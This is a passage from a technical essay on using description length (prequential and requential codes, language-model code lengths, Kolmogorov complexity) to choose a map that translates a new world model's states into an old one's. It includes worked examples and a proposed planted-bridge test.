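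Larger models also had shorter requential codes at the same loss, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold, partly because decoding a larger model uses more computation. Still, a wide family of bridges could have a smaller map term than a narrow one, although counting parameters suggests the opposite.

The requential code length can still be longer than necessary. It depends on the teacher, and Qiu and colleagues shortened it by averaging the teacher's weights over time and by periodically restarting the teacher from the student. It also never decreases during training, even if the student forgets what it learned early on. Because the code describes the student, the designer has to use the student as the bridge. A map fitted by least squares or written by hand has no requential code length until a student has learned to imitate it.

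### How the preferred map changes with sample size

If two bridges have map terms L₁ < L₂ and losses ℓ₁ > ℓ₂ per pair, their totals are equal at

n = (L₂ − L₁)/(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

The final bridge in the four-block example takes 4,020 bits and has a loss of 0.4. Suppose a simpler bridge takes 500 bits and has a loss of 0.6. The simpler bridge has the shorter total code length when there are fewer than 17,600 pairs.

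In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training follows the same pattern. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and each image contained three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. To estimate the map term for a clue, they shuffled the other two, trained a network on the result and measured the area under its loss curve. They then calculated the sample sizes at which one clue should replace another.

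The networks switched clues at close to the predicted dataset sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 across configurations. They relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when there were more. In a separate set-up with watermarks, they used shape at intermediate dataset sizes and watermarks at larger ones. Adding patterns to the watermark bank made that clue harder to learn and delayed the switch to it. The changes were gradual because networks can combine clues, while the theory treats each one separately.

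None of these networks had an explicit penalty for complexity. Stitching layers trained by gradient descent are therefore likely to be biased toward short maps before the designer applies the rule, and the candidates from a small sample may not include the map that the rule would choose from a larger sample.

The formula above treats each map term as fixed, but estimates based on learning curves change with the sample. Take the lookup table for 64 new states and two old ones. Suppose the new states are equally common, and the table predicts perfectly for states that have occurred and guesses for the rest. Each new state then takes 1 bit when it first occurs, so the prequential code eventually reaches 64 bits, the size of the table. The average excess description length is about 3 bits after 20 pairs, 17 after 64 and 61 after 304 (the average number needed to complete the table), and it eventually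 approaches 64. Per pair, it rises from 0.13 bits at 20 pairs to about 0.3 at 100 and then falls.

Donoway and colleagues take such a rise as a sign that a model is learning something new. When fine-tuning only brings out an ability the model already has, they expect the figure per example to fall from the start. In experiments they summarise, teaching a language model a related skill beforehand reduced the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. A bridge that starts from a pretrained network could likewise have a much smaller map term than the same bridge trained from random weights.

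For large models, the map term may never reach a final size. Finzi and colleagues combine the area estimate with the usual scaling law, in which the avoidable loss falls as n^(−β). With unlimited computation, the epiplexity then grows as n^(1−β). For language models, β is about 0.28, so ten times as much data raises the map term about fivefold.

A bridge's map term can grow without increasing its disadvantage. If the more complex bridge in the example keeps training after 4,000 pairs, its loss falls below 0.4 bits per pair and its estimated map term rises above 4,020 bits. But every later pair takes fewer than 0.4 bits, so its total code length is shorter than the formula gives. If the simpler bridge has stopped improving, the switch to the more complex bridge comes before 17,600 pairs.

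## Language models as compressors

The codes in the last three sections describe a bridge through its weights or its training data. A bridge can also be text, such as a short program or English instructions, and a language model gives text a code length. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol), and more probable text gets a shorter code.

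### From token probabilities to a message

The conversion uses *arithmetic coding*. Suppose Alice wants to send a text to Bob, who has the same model. She divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. She keeps the part for the text's first token, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. Then she sends Bob a binary number that identifies the final interval.

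Suppose a text has three tokens, the last of which marks the end, and their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Alice's interval might shrink from [0, 1) to [0, 0.5), then to [0.125, 0.25) and finally to [0.125, 0.140625). The last interval contains exactly the numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.001000, so Alice sends the six bits 001000. Bob runs the same model and recovers the tokens one at a time by checking which token's part of the interval contains the binary number 0.001000.

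For a text x and a prompt c, the code length is

L_M(x | c) = −Σ log₂ p_M(x_t | c, x_<t),

where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t stands for the tokens before it. In the example this gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The interval rarely lines up so neatly with a binary number, but Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, proves that the shortest message is always less than two bits longer than the formula. The designer doesn't need to build an encoder, because, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out, the model's loss already gives the compressed size.

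A fixed program that contains the model and the decoder can turn the message back into x. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore uses L_M as an upper bound:

K(x|c) ≤ L_M(x | c) + a constant.

For a bridge, c holds descriptions of both world models. A language model can condition on c directly, whereas with a compressor like gzip we have to estimate the conditional length by subtracting the compressed length of c from that of c and the bridge together.

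### What the constant hides

The constant covers everything that Alice and Bob must share, which Hu lists as the model, the tokeniser, the separators and formatting, the rule for cutting long prompts, and the coder. The weights alone take 112 gigabits for a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, so the inequality is useless as a bound on the absolute complexity of a one-line rule.

Choosing between two bridges requires only the difference between their totals, so the constant cancels if the same model scores both bridges in the same format with the same prompt. It does not cancel if different models score them, or if one bridge is measured by language-model code length and the other by parameter count, unless Bob already has the language model. A designer who tries 16 prompts and keeps the best one for each bridge has to add 4 bits to each total, because Bob needs to know which prompt to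 use. Even when the constant cancels, each bridge has its own slack, so the difference between two code lengths can be far from the difference between the true complexities.

The link between prediction and compression has been known for decades. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) measured how well large models compress data. They compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

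| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed images better than PNG (58.5% of the original size) and speech better than FLAC (30.3%), formats designed for images and audio. The paper's abstract gives slightly better figures for Chinchilla than its table does. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

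The last column adds two bytes per parameter, which makes Chinchilla's total 140 times the size of the original file. At these compression rates, Chinchilla's total would fall below the small transformer's only after about 1.6 terabytes of text. Delétang and colleagues conclude that every dataset size has its own best model size. Compressing any single bridge would save far fewer bytes than a model of this size takes up, so the method makes sense only if the language model is treated as given, like the two world models, and its size is left out of the total.

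The tokeniser also affects compression. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers with 38 million parameters, and the one that read single characters compressed Wikipedia to 6.4% of its original size. The one with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens compressed it to 9.0%, a message 40% longer. With 200,000 parameters, the larger vocabulary did better, compressing the text to 19.3%, compared with 22.9% for single characters.

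### Turning a bridge into text

A language model assigns code lengths to text, not to weight matrices, so the designer first has to write the bridge as text. A program is the easiest form to score. The prompt lists the variables of both world models with their units and ranges, and the bridge is a function that takes a state of the new model and returns a state of the old one. The function's code length given this prompt is the map term. The designer then runs the function on the pairs and encodes its errors in the usual way, so the data term doesn't depend on the language model.

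A translation manual in English can express mappings that are awkward to program, for example that the old temperature is the average kinetic energy of the particles in a region. The manual can't be run as code, so a language model has to apply it. For each pair of states, the designer puts the manual and the new state into the prompt and computes −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the correct old state. The sum over all pairs is the data term. Errors in the manual and the model's failures to follow it can both increase this sum. A capable model might also predict the old state well without the manual, so the designer should score the pairs without it too, and keep the manual only if it shortens the data term by more than its own length.

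The remaining option is to print a neural bridge's weights as numbers, which works badly. If the 147,840 parameters of the affine map between 384-dimensional states look like independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, each parameter printed to four decimal places takes at least 11 bits on average under any code, for a total of 1.6 megabits. Rounding them first to the best grid from the earlier quantisation example would reduce this to about 0.87 megabits, but a code based on the normal distribution already achieves that, so the language model adds nothing. Delétang and colleagues also found little redundancy in real weights. gzip reduced those of their 38-million-parameter transformer only to 92.2% of their original size, and LZMA2, a stronger compressor, to 89.1%.

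A language model could in principle recognise a famous matrix from its digits, but a program that names the matrix makes this unnecessary. Naming does not help with the many stitched bridges that have no known description shorter than their weights. For those, only the methods of the earlier sections are practical.

### A 20-token rule and a long table

Suppose the new model has 1,000 equally common states and the old model has two, "hot" and "cold". One candidate bridge is a line of code that compares a temperature variable with a threshold. The line has 20 tokens averaging 2 bits each, so its map term is 40 bits. It is wrong for five of the states.

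The other candidate is a lookup table with 1,000 lines of 8 tokens each. Seven tokens in each line are punctuation and a state number that goes up by one. At 0.02 bits each, they add 0.14 bits per line. The eighth token is "hot" or "cold", which takes 1 bit if the model cannot predict it. In that case the whole table takes 1,140 bits.

| Text | Tokens | Map term, bits | Pairs needed to beat the rule |
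|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 20 | 40 | – |
| Table, entries unpredictable | 8,000 | 1,140 | 24,000 |
| Table, model's predictions follow the rule | 8,000 | 185 | 3,300 |
| Rule with a list of five exceptions | about 45 | 100 | 1,400 |

The table is 400 times longer than the rule in tokens but only 28 times longer in bits. The gap shrinks further with a better language model. If the prompt gives the temperature of each state, a strong model may infer the pattern after a few lines, and the entries then take about 45 bits in total instead of 1,000. The table would then replace the rule at 3,300 pairs instead of 24,000, even though its text and the function it computes are unchanged.

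The text in the last row computes the same function as the table, using five state numbers of about 10 bits each and a little syntax. Even a strong model's code for the table is 85 bits longer than this version. Scoring only the texts that happen to be available is therefore not enough, and someone also has to search for shorter equivalents.

### How well language models find short programs

Language models can help with this search because they can write programs and also score them. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models for the shortest program that prints a given sequence of bytes. Their opening example is a sequence of 74 bytes (592 bits) built from some irregular numbers and several runs with a constant step. gzip cannot shorten it. Arithmetic coding with a language model takes 416 bits, not counting the weights. A program in a small language designed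 for the test takes 320 bits, of which 181 list the irregular numbers. The program specifies a run from 110 to 173 in steps of 3 with 24 bits. The language model's code uses about 11 bits for the first number of the next run alone, because nothing signals that a new run begins.

The test used audio, text and DNA, cut into sequences of 128 bytes, and synthetic sequences produced by random programs.

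| Model | Correct programs, real data | Correct programs, synthetic data | Size relative to gzip's output, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 6.5–35.6% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4–83.8% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on the task | at most 0.1% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

The last column covers correct programs only. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of the correct programs that the two general models wrote for real data, and over 95% just repeated the input in some form. The specially trained model wrote short programs for the kind of sequence it had seen in training, but almost never wrote a correct program for real data.

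Part of the excess length comes from how the programs were encoded. Yoran and colleagues compressed the Python programs with gzip, which works poorly on short code, and measured the length of the trained model's programs with a simple uniform code over functions and arguments. They suggest using small language models trained on programs as a better code, but did not test this.

Both general models date from 2024, and current models are far better at programming, so the success rates are probably out of date, though there seems to be no published rerun. Searching for a bridge is also easier in one respect, because a program that is wrong for a few states is still a candidate, just with a longer data term. A failed search can miss the best bridge, but it can't make a bad one look good, because the designer can run every program and count its errors.

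### Familiar concepts get short codes

A language model's probabilities reflect what people have written about. Suppose the new model has 1,000 variables and a bridge only has to name the one that corresponds to the old model's temperature. A code that treats all variables alike takes 10 bits. If one variable is named "temperature", a language model might give it a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the others. Naming that variable then takes 0.15 bits, and naming any other takes 13.3 bits.

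This helps when names are informative. The people who named the variable probably had the same quantity in mind as the people who wrote the agent's goal, and the designer benefits from that knowledge without writing it into the rule. But the variable called "temperature" might hold the reading of a sensor in the sun, while variable 512, which has no descriptive name, tracks the temperature of the room. The wrong variable's 13-bit advantage is easy to overcome if the evidence includes its failures, since two errors in 1,000 pairs take 19 bits to correct. If the two variables agree on every recorded pair, the rule chooses the wrong one because of its name.

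The bias grows when the correct bridge needs a concept that has no name. Hu gives the example of a horse. One dictionary entry is enough to translate the word between English and Chinese, but people who have never encountered a horse need a description of its anatomy and behaviour. If the correct bridge needs a definition of 200 tokens at 3 bits each, its map term is 600 bits, compared with 40 for the familiar rule. If the familiar rule is wrong on 0.5% of pairs, it takes about 12,000 pairs for the correct bridge to have the shorter total description length.

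The ideal rule gives the program both world models as input. A language model's code length also depends on the large share of human writing the model was trained on, so it approximates a different quantity. Some of that writing is relevant, because people wrote the goal in human terms. But it is a poor guide to the parts of a new world model that go beyond what people have described, which is where an unfamiliar map is most likely to be correct.

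A simple check is to replace every variable name with a neutral label, such as v1 to v1000, and score the candidate maps again. If the ranking changes, the original ranking depended on the names. The designer then has to decide whether the names are trustworthy, because code length doesn't measure that.

### Wording, prompts and measurement noise

Many texts compute the same map. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on which one the designer wrote down, but L_M does, so a comment or a long variable name adds bits. In an extreme case from Pass, someone appends a random string to a proof. The string adds its full length to the proof's description although it contributes nothing to the mathematics.

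Pass recommends scoring a canonical form where one exists. For a program, this could mean deleting comments, renaming local variables in a fixed way and applying a standard formatter. Where no canonical form exists, Pass suggests having a language model reword the text before scoring it, in the hope of removing padding, but leaves the method for future work. A designer can also score many versions of each bridge and keep the shortest, because every text that computes the map gives a valid upper bound. Each bridge should get the same number of attempts, or the one with the most attempts has an unfair advantage.

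A prompt can also make the code longer. With true conditional complexity, extra input never adds more than a constant, because a program can ignore it. Pass notes that a language model can't be relied on to ignore a misleading prompt, which may add many bits to the code. Hurwitz and colleagues warn that language models give unpredictable results on texts joined end to end, probably because such sequences look unlike the training data. A prompt that joins two machine-generated descriptions of world models could easily have this problem. The remedy is to score each bridge with and without the descriptions and take the shorter length, plus one bit to tell Bob which version to decode.

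Small changes in input format can have large effects on how a language model's losses relate to program length. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) measured how closely models' losses on sequences of digits followed the length of the programs that generate those sequences. On their scale, a predictor that favours short programs in the ideal way scores 0, and one that ignores program length scores 1. One model with 12 billion parameters scored 2.47 on plain digits and −1.74 when a space followed each digit. In another family of models, an apparent trend with size between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters disappeared under the same change of format.

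Zenil and colleagues also found that a model on a shared server can return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt each time. Pass shows that these errors can add up over the whole text, so they affect long texts most. An error of 0.01 bits per token could change the 20-token rule's length by 0.2 bits and the table's by 80 bits. Bob also needs exactly the same probabilities as Alice to decode the message, so the total is a proper code length only if the model runs deterministically.

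### Do log-probabilities measure complexity?

Hu argues that choosing between explanations requires only a reproducible upper bound on each one's complexity, not the exact value. In Hu's proposal, a concept is a group of texts, and a sample from each group serves as its prompt. A new text joins the concept whose prompt gives it the shortest code. If the text already belongs to a group, Hu leaves it out of that group's prompt and moves it only if the improvement exceeds a small margin, so that noise doesn't move texts back and forth. Bridges could compete to predict old states in the same way. However, Hu describes methods rather than experiments, and the competition compares only how well each concept predicts the text, so a designer would have to add the map term.

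Pass makes a stronger connection by using the language model itself as the machine that runs programs in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. A program is a string of bits that fixes the model's random choices as it generates text, and the complexity of a text is the length of the shortest string that makes the model generate it. This is the arithmetic code again, so L_M, which anyone with the model's probabilities can compute, is within two bits of an exact complexity.

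For models that reason before answering, Pass adds the logarithm of the computing cost. The reasoning may stop after any number of tokens t, and the complexity is the minimum over t of

−log₂ p(text | prompt and the first t tokens of reasoning) + log₂ (cost of t tokens).

Pass takes the median of this quantity over many runs. If 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduce a bridge's code from 300 bits to 40, and each token counts as one unit, the reasoning adds only about 10 bits to the total. This is attractive for bridges because a map that a model can work out from the two descriptions is simple given both world models. The model must not have access to the pairs while it reasons, or it could copy them into the map.

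A universal machine can simulate any other machine for a fixed number of extra bits, but a language model that writes text directly has no such guarantee. The code length it assigns to a text can therefore exceed the text's true complexity by any amount.

Zenil and colleagues base their objection on this gap. The ideal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, weights each program of length L by 2^(−L). Training a language model minimises its loss on the training text, which is lowest when the model matches the probabilities in that text. This objective doesn't involve programs or their lengths, so good compression may show only that a model has captured repetition and frequencies. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could still learn algorithms internally. They also accept Wan and Mei's argument that a trained model combined with a decoder yields valid short programs,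 but add that a bound can improve with training without approaching the true value.

They compared 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, against a simple code that predicts each digit from the frequencies so far, using sequences made up of only three different digits. A mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of 0.1 needs at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits more than the code. On its worst 24-digit sequence, each model needed between 4.5 and 128 bits more, with a median of 36.5. In longer tests of six models, the excess levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for three and kept growing for the others. These figures exclude the probability that the models gave to anything but the three digits, which reached 83% in one case. Zenil and colleagues also exempt frontier systems such as Fable and Astra, which they no longer regard as purely statistical.

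In a larger test that included some frontier systems, *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny computer and calculated the exact probabilities that a predictor favouring short programs should give. Models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but 45 of the 46 set-ups whose probabilities were available were further from the exact ones than a predictor that chooses 0, 1 or "end" at random. Larger models gave more correct answers but no better probabilities. The prompt did not describe the computer or the preference for short programs, so there was no particular reason to expect a model to match the exact probabilities, as Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge. The gap between answers and probabilities still matters for bridges because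 a code length depends only on the probabilities, so a model that applies a translation manual correctly can produce a long data term if it is badly calibrated.

The objection is convincing when a language model's code length is used to estimate the complexity of raw data, such as a long table or printed weights. It is much weaker when the text is a program. A few tokens of code can reverse the order of the units, and a line or two can define the discrete cosine transform. The earlier code lengths for both maps were far too long. In both cases the program captures the algorithmic regularity, so the language model only has to encode a short piece of ordinary code, and it doesn't need to predict that code well. A code that gives equal probability to 131,072 possible tokens uses 17 bits per token, so the 20-token rule would take 340 bits instead of 40, still far below the 1,140 bits of the unpredictable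 table. Most of the saving comes from finding the program, and the language model's probabilities matter mainly when the candidates are already short.

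## How far a computed ranking can depart from the ideal one

The discrete cosine transform takes 611 kilobits as a list of angles but only a line or two as a program. An excess like this does no harm if every candidate bridge has the same amount of it, but unequal excesses can reverse a ranking. Let K_i be the ideal total description length of bridge i, and suppose that a proxy gives it the length L_i = K_i + s_i, where s_i is the slack. For two bridges,

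L₂ − L₁ = (K₂ − K₁) + (s₂ − s₁).

If bridge 1 is truly shorter, the proxy ranks it first only when the difference in length, K₂ − K₁, exceeds the difference in slack, s₁ − s₂.

The example with 64 states failed this test at 1,000 pairs. The lookup table's function had a total of 20.6 bits when written as a rule with one exception, 35.9 fewer than the one-bit bridge. Writing it as a table added 54.4 bits of slack, so its computed total was 18.5 bits longer than the bridge's and it wrongly ranked below the bridge.

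If both maps use the same code for their errors, and we treat that code as part of the selection rule, the computed description length can differ from the ideal one only in the term for describing the map.

### Why a large margin is not proof

No program can compute the slack s = L − K for every map. The proxy L is computable, so a program that computed s could subtract it from L to get K, which is uncomputable. Finding a shorter description of a map reveals some of its slack, but for maps of this size, Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that none remains.

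A margin is still evidence about the ideal ranking. Every code corresponds to a probability distribution, and if maps were drawn from that distribution, the chance of a map having more than k bits of slack would be at most 2^(−k). A margin of 30 bits would then give the wrong ranking less than once in a billion cases.

No code's distribution exactly matches the one that trained bridges come from. In the survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) prove a version of the bound that allows for this. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the code's distribution and the true one give to the same event. For strings of n bits, the code length exceeds K by at most a term of order log n + log(1/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. A larger margin allows a smaller δ but leaves ε unchanged. If one bridge in a hundred has a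 short program that the code misses, the ranking may be wrong in up to 1% of cases, however large the margin.

### A rotation generated from a seed

Slack can be nearly as large as the code length itself. Suppose the correct bridge is a rotation in 384 dimensions, generated by a short program. The program expands a 128-bit seed into a stream of random-looking numbers, fills a 384×384 matrix with them, and makes the columns orthonormal. In a language with library functions for these steps, the program, including the seed, takes a few hundred bits. With 100,000 pairs, the parameter count assigns the same rotation a code length of 611 kilobits.

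Large matrices with short descriptions of this kind are common. Finzi and colleagues explain that JAX, a machine-learning library, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Any layer that keeps its random initial weights therefore has such a description.

Learned codes don't find the seed either. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from random bits. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Finzi and colleagues prove that n bits of such output have a time-bounded entropy of almost exactly n bits and an epiplexity close to a constant, so the output is almost pure noise to a learner who doesn't know the seed. Yet a fast program that prints any one output needs to contain only the seed and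 a fixed number of further bits, a few hundred bits in total.

A fast code that shortened pseudorandom rotations could also be used to tell them apart from truly random ones, which it could almost never shorten.

A least-squares fit can still recover the rotation from pairs as easily as any other rotation. The variational and prequential codes then describe it in about as many bits as a truly random one, and no efficient requential code could be nearly as short as the seed. Flipping a single bit of the seed produces an unrelated rotation, so a nearly correct seed gives no guidance in a search through the 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A language model gives the rotation a short code only if someone writes down the program that generates it.

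Whether this slack changes the choice depends on the data term. Suppose the target is one of ten labels for each of 100,000 inputs, and the rival is the rank-8 affine map, with a map term of 54 kilobits. If the rotation saves one more bit per label than the rival, its data term is 100 kilobits shorter. Its total is still 457 kilobits longer by parameter count. But the rotation's short program takes at most 1 kilobit, and the rival's map term can't be negative, so the rotation's true total is at least 99 kilobits shorter. This is one of the few cases where the true order is certain, because the short program is known.

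With direct matching, the same slack would hardly matter, because errors about 1% smaller would make up for it.

### The assumption behind the hard cases

These results assume that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are fast to compute, but no fast algorithm can invert them except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that they exist. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that if they do, some N-bit strings have short, fast programs, with seeds of only √N bits, that polynomial-time search misses. It also shows why the assumption is hard to remove, since proving that polynomial-time search misses such programs would prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, so a fast algorithm could find the length of the shortest fast program and then determine its bits one at a time.

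P versus NP was still open in December 2026. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to a proof. He reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had used that hypothesis to derive conditions under which one-way functions exist. The refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions, because the new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial time.

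The same assumption determines whether slack is hard to compute under a time limit. Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Unlike K, Kᵗ can be computed by running every short program for t steps, but this takes exponential time. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) sets out a theorem by Liu and Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard" on average. "Mildly hard" means that every fast algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, where p is some polynomial.

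That failure rate is modest, and it applies to uniformly random strings, whereas bridges come from training. According to *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam extended the equivalence to strings from any efficient sampling process. Training runs started from random seeds are such processes, so if one-way functions don't exist, fast algorithms could estimate the complexity of their typical outputs, and a designer could then measure most of the slack.

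### Inverse maps and time limits

A bridge maps new states to old ones. When running time is limited, a simple map from old states to new ones doesn't guarantee a simple bridge. Without a time limit, an invertible map and its inverse have the same complexity up to a constant, because a short program can compute the inverse by trying inputs until one gives the right output. With 64-bit states, that can take 2⁶⁴ attempts (about 18 billion billion) for a single state.

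Under a time limit, a short program for a map doesn't imply a short one for its inverse. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions with exactly one input for each output. They show that encoding the input and then the output takes fewer bits than encoding them in the reverse order, by a margin that grows faster than log n.

They also trained transformers to predict eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton whose behaviour is almost unpredictable. The models reached the lowest possible loss when predicting forwards but stayed above it when predicting backwards. Chess records showed a milder asymmetry. With enough computation, models trained to predict a game's moves from its final position had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity than models trained to predict the position from the moves, so the harder direction also needed the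 longer map.

Suppose an old state is a row of cells and the new state is the same row eight steps later. The map from old to new is short and fast, but the agent needs the map from new to old. The ideal rule would accept a program that tries every possible old row, because K ignores running time. This is a weakness of the ideal, because an agent has to compute U(φ(x)) for every future state it considers, and it can't plan with a bridge that takes centuries per state. A limit on running time is therefore part of what the designer wants, as well as a concession to what computers can do.

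A mild penalty for running time isn't enough to rule out very slow programs. Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity adds log₂ t bits for a program that runs for t steps, so 2⁶⁴ steps would add only 64 bits. A fixed limit on running time excludes such programs.

Trained maps provide a second argument for a time limit. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which learned chess from a short algorithm and the rules of the game. Without a time limit, its megabytes of weights contain almost no information, because the algorithm reproduces them. The same problem arises for a trained map between world models. If the new model can generate observations and the old one can encode them, a script could produce its own pairs and train the map from a fixed seed. If the script takes 5 kilobytes, the map term is at most about 40 kilobits, whether the script fits an orthogonal map or an affine one.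 K then hardly distinguishes the two families, although counting parameters puts them 617 kilobits apart. The weights count again if the limit leaves enough time to apply the map but not to train it.

However, the designer has to choose the limit, and raising it may change the order of the bridges by shortening one more than another. The designer should state the limit along with the result, and check whether a limit ten times as high leads to the same bridge.

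### Why good compression is not enough

Suppose that a designer had a fast compressor whose code lengths came close to the time-bounded ideal. Goldberg and colleagues explain what this would provide. Any code length c(x) defines a distribution in which x has a probability proportional to 2^(−c(x)). Let D be an unknown source, let |D| be the length of the shortest program that samples from it, and suppose that the compressor comes within e bits of the ideal, on average, for batches of m samples. The resulting predictions of a further sample then have an average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth of at most about

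(|D| + e + O(log m)) / m bits.

With |D| = 1,000, e = 500 and m = 10,000, this is 0.15 bits plus a small correction. A nearly ideal compressor therefore contains a good predictor, but extracting its predictions may take exponential time if there are many possible outcomes.

Bridge selection also needs the length of a map *given both world models*. A fast way to compute conditional lengths would also give unconditional ones, since the condition can be empty. Goldberg and colleagues say it is unclear whether the reverse holds. One workaround is to compress the models with and without the bridge and subtract the two lengths. Symmetry of information makes this difference nearly right for K itself, but this can fail under a time limit.

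Suppose a world model contains the product of two random 1,024-bit primes and the bridge has to contain the primes. Describing the product takes about 2,000 bits. Describing the product and the primes together takes about the same number, because a program can store the primes and multiply them. Subtracting the first length from the second therefore gives the bridge a length near zero. But as far as anyone knows, a fast program that receives only the product needs hundreds of additional bits to output the primes.

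Ordinary compressors have a simpler version of the problem. Goldberg and colleagues warn that a good overall compression rate doesn't guarantee accurate conditional predictions. A compressor could compress a gigabyte of model descriptions well and still fail to detect that one line of the bridge refers to variable 17.

The survey also describes a more positive result for codes that send data in order. Hirahara and Nanashima consider sources divided into short blocks. They prove that a fast algorithm can predict the next symbol to any fixed accuracy exactly when the lengths of fast conditional descriptions of the blocks add up to nearly the source's entropy. This holds for each source individually and doesn't assume that one-way functions don't exist. It supports prequential codes for sources that are learnable in this sense, but it doesn't establish whether the old model's states are such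 a source. Goldberg and colleagues add that these results don't yet give guarantees for actual language models.

### Loose codes and failed searches

A computed description length can be too long for two reasons, which need different remedies. Either the code is loose, so that even its shortest description of a map is much too long, or the code allows a short description of a good map but the search during training doesn't find it.

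*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* shows how design choices loosen the bound on description length, which matters because better training can't fix a code whose shortest description is long. In its program-running transformers, the map term is at most |z| + log₂ R bits plus a constant if the weights are quantised, every layer has the same weights, and there are just enough extra tokens to hold the program's |z| bits. R is the maximum number of extra tokens. For a 500-bit program and R = 10,000, the bound is about 513 bits plus the constant. If the transformer always uses R extra tokens, the bound grows in proportion to R, however short the program is. If each layer also has its own weights, the bound grows with the number of layers as well.

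In the parity experiment, the code allowed a short solution, but training found neither the short description nor the right map. With the pseudorandom rotation, by contrast, training finds the right map but not its short description.

A designer who already knows a good map can tell the two failures apart by encoding that map by hand and measuring its description length. If the length is large, the designer should look for a different code or write the map as a program. If the length is small but training ends with a longer description, other starting points or another optimiser may help.

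### Testing proxies with planted bridges

Nobody knows in advance which map between two real neural world models is right, but a designer can construct a test case where the right map is known and check which computable approximations rank it first.

1. Record the old model's states, apply a known rotation to them, and treat the results as the states of a new model. The correct bridge is the reverse rotation, which takes only a few more bits to describe.
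2. Add decoys that agree with the planted bridge on most pairs and differ on states that the designer has chosen.
3. Compute each proxy twice, once with the planted bridge written in by hand and once after training from random weights.
4. Repeat the test with different seeds, sample sizes and levels of precision.
5. Apply the proxies that passed to the real candidates and compare their rankings.

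The planted maps should include some that are likely to expose slack.

| Planted bridge | Shortest known description | Code length by family |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed order of units | a line of code | 2,750 bits |
| Discrete cosine transform | a line or two of code | 611 kilobits |
| Rotation from a 128-bit seed | a few hundred bits | 611 kilobits |
| Rotation from physical noise | about 611 kilobits | 611 kilobits |

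The last two rows are a control. If one-way functions exist, no fast proxy can distinguish these rotations by their weights. If a proxy gives the seeded rotation a much shorter code, a mistake in the test has probably given it access to the seed.

The margin between two maps depends partly on incidental choices such as parameter precision. In Step 4, one extra bit of precision per parameter adds 74 kilobits to the difference between the affine and orthogonal maps, so a smaller margin between those families may be due only to rounding. The designer should therefore report the margin in bits, its spread across seeds, and the number of pairs at which the order would reverse.

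Suppose the parameter count favours bridge A by 40 kilobits, while a requential code favours bridge B by 5 kilobits, with a spread of 2 kilobits across seeds. The two proxies can differ from the ideal description length by different amounts, so the larger margin isn't more trustworthy. The designer should put off choosing, find states that A and B translate differently, and collect pairs from those states.

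Agreement between proxies is weak evidence that they are accurate. The parameter count, the variational code and the prequential code all miss the seed of a pseudorandom rotation, so they can agree closely and all be 600 kilobits too high. A written program is a more independent check, because one short program is enough to show that the other lengths were far too high. Passing a planted test is also limited evidence, because a real bridge may have a regularity that nobody planted, and a wrong bridge may really have the shorter description.

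## Short, accurate maps that carry the wrong content

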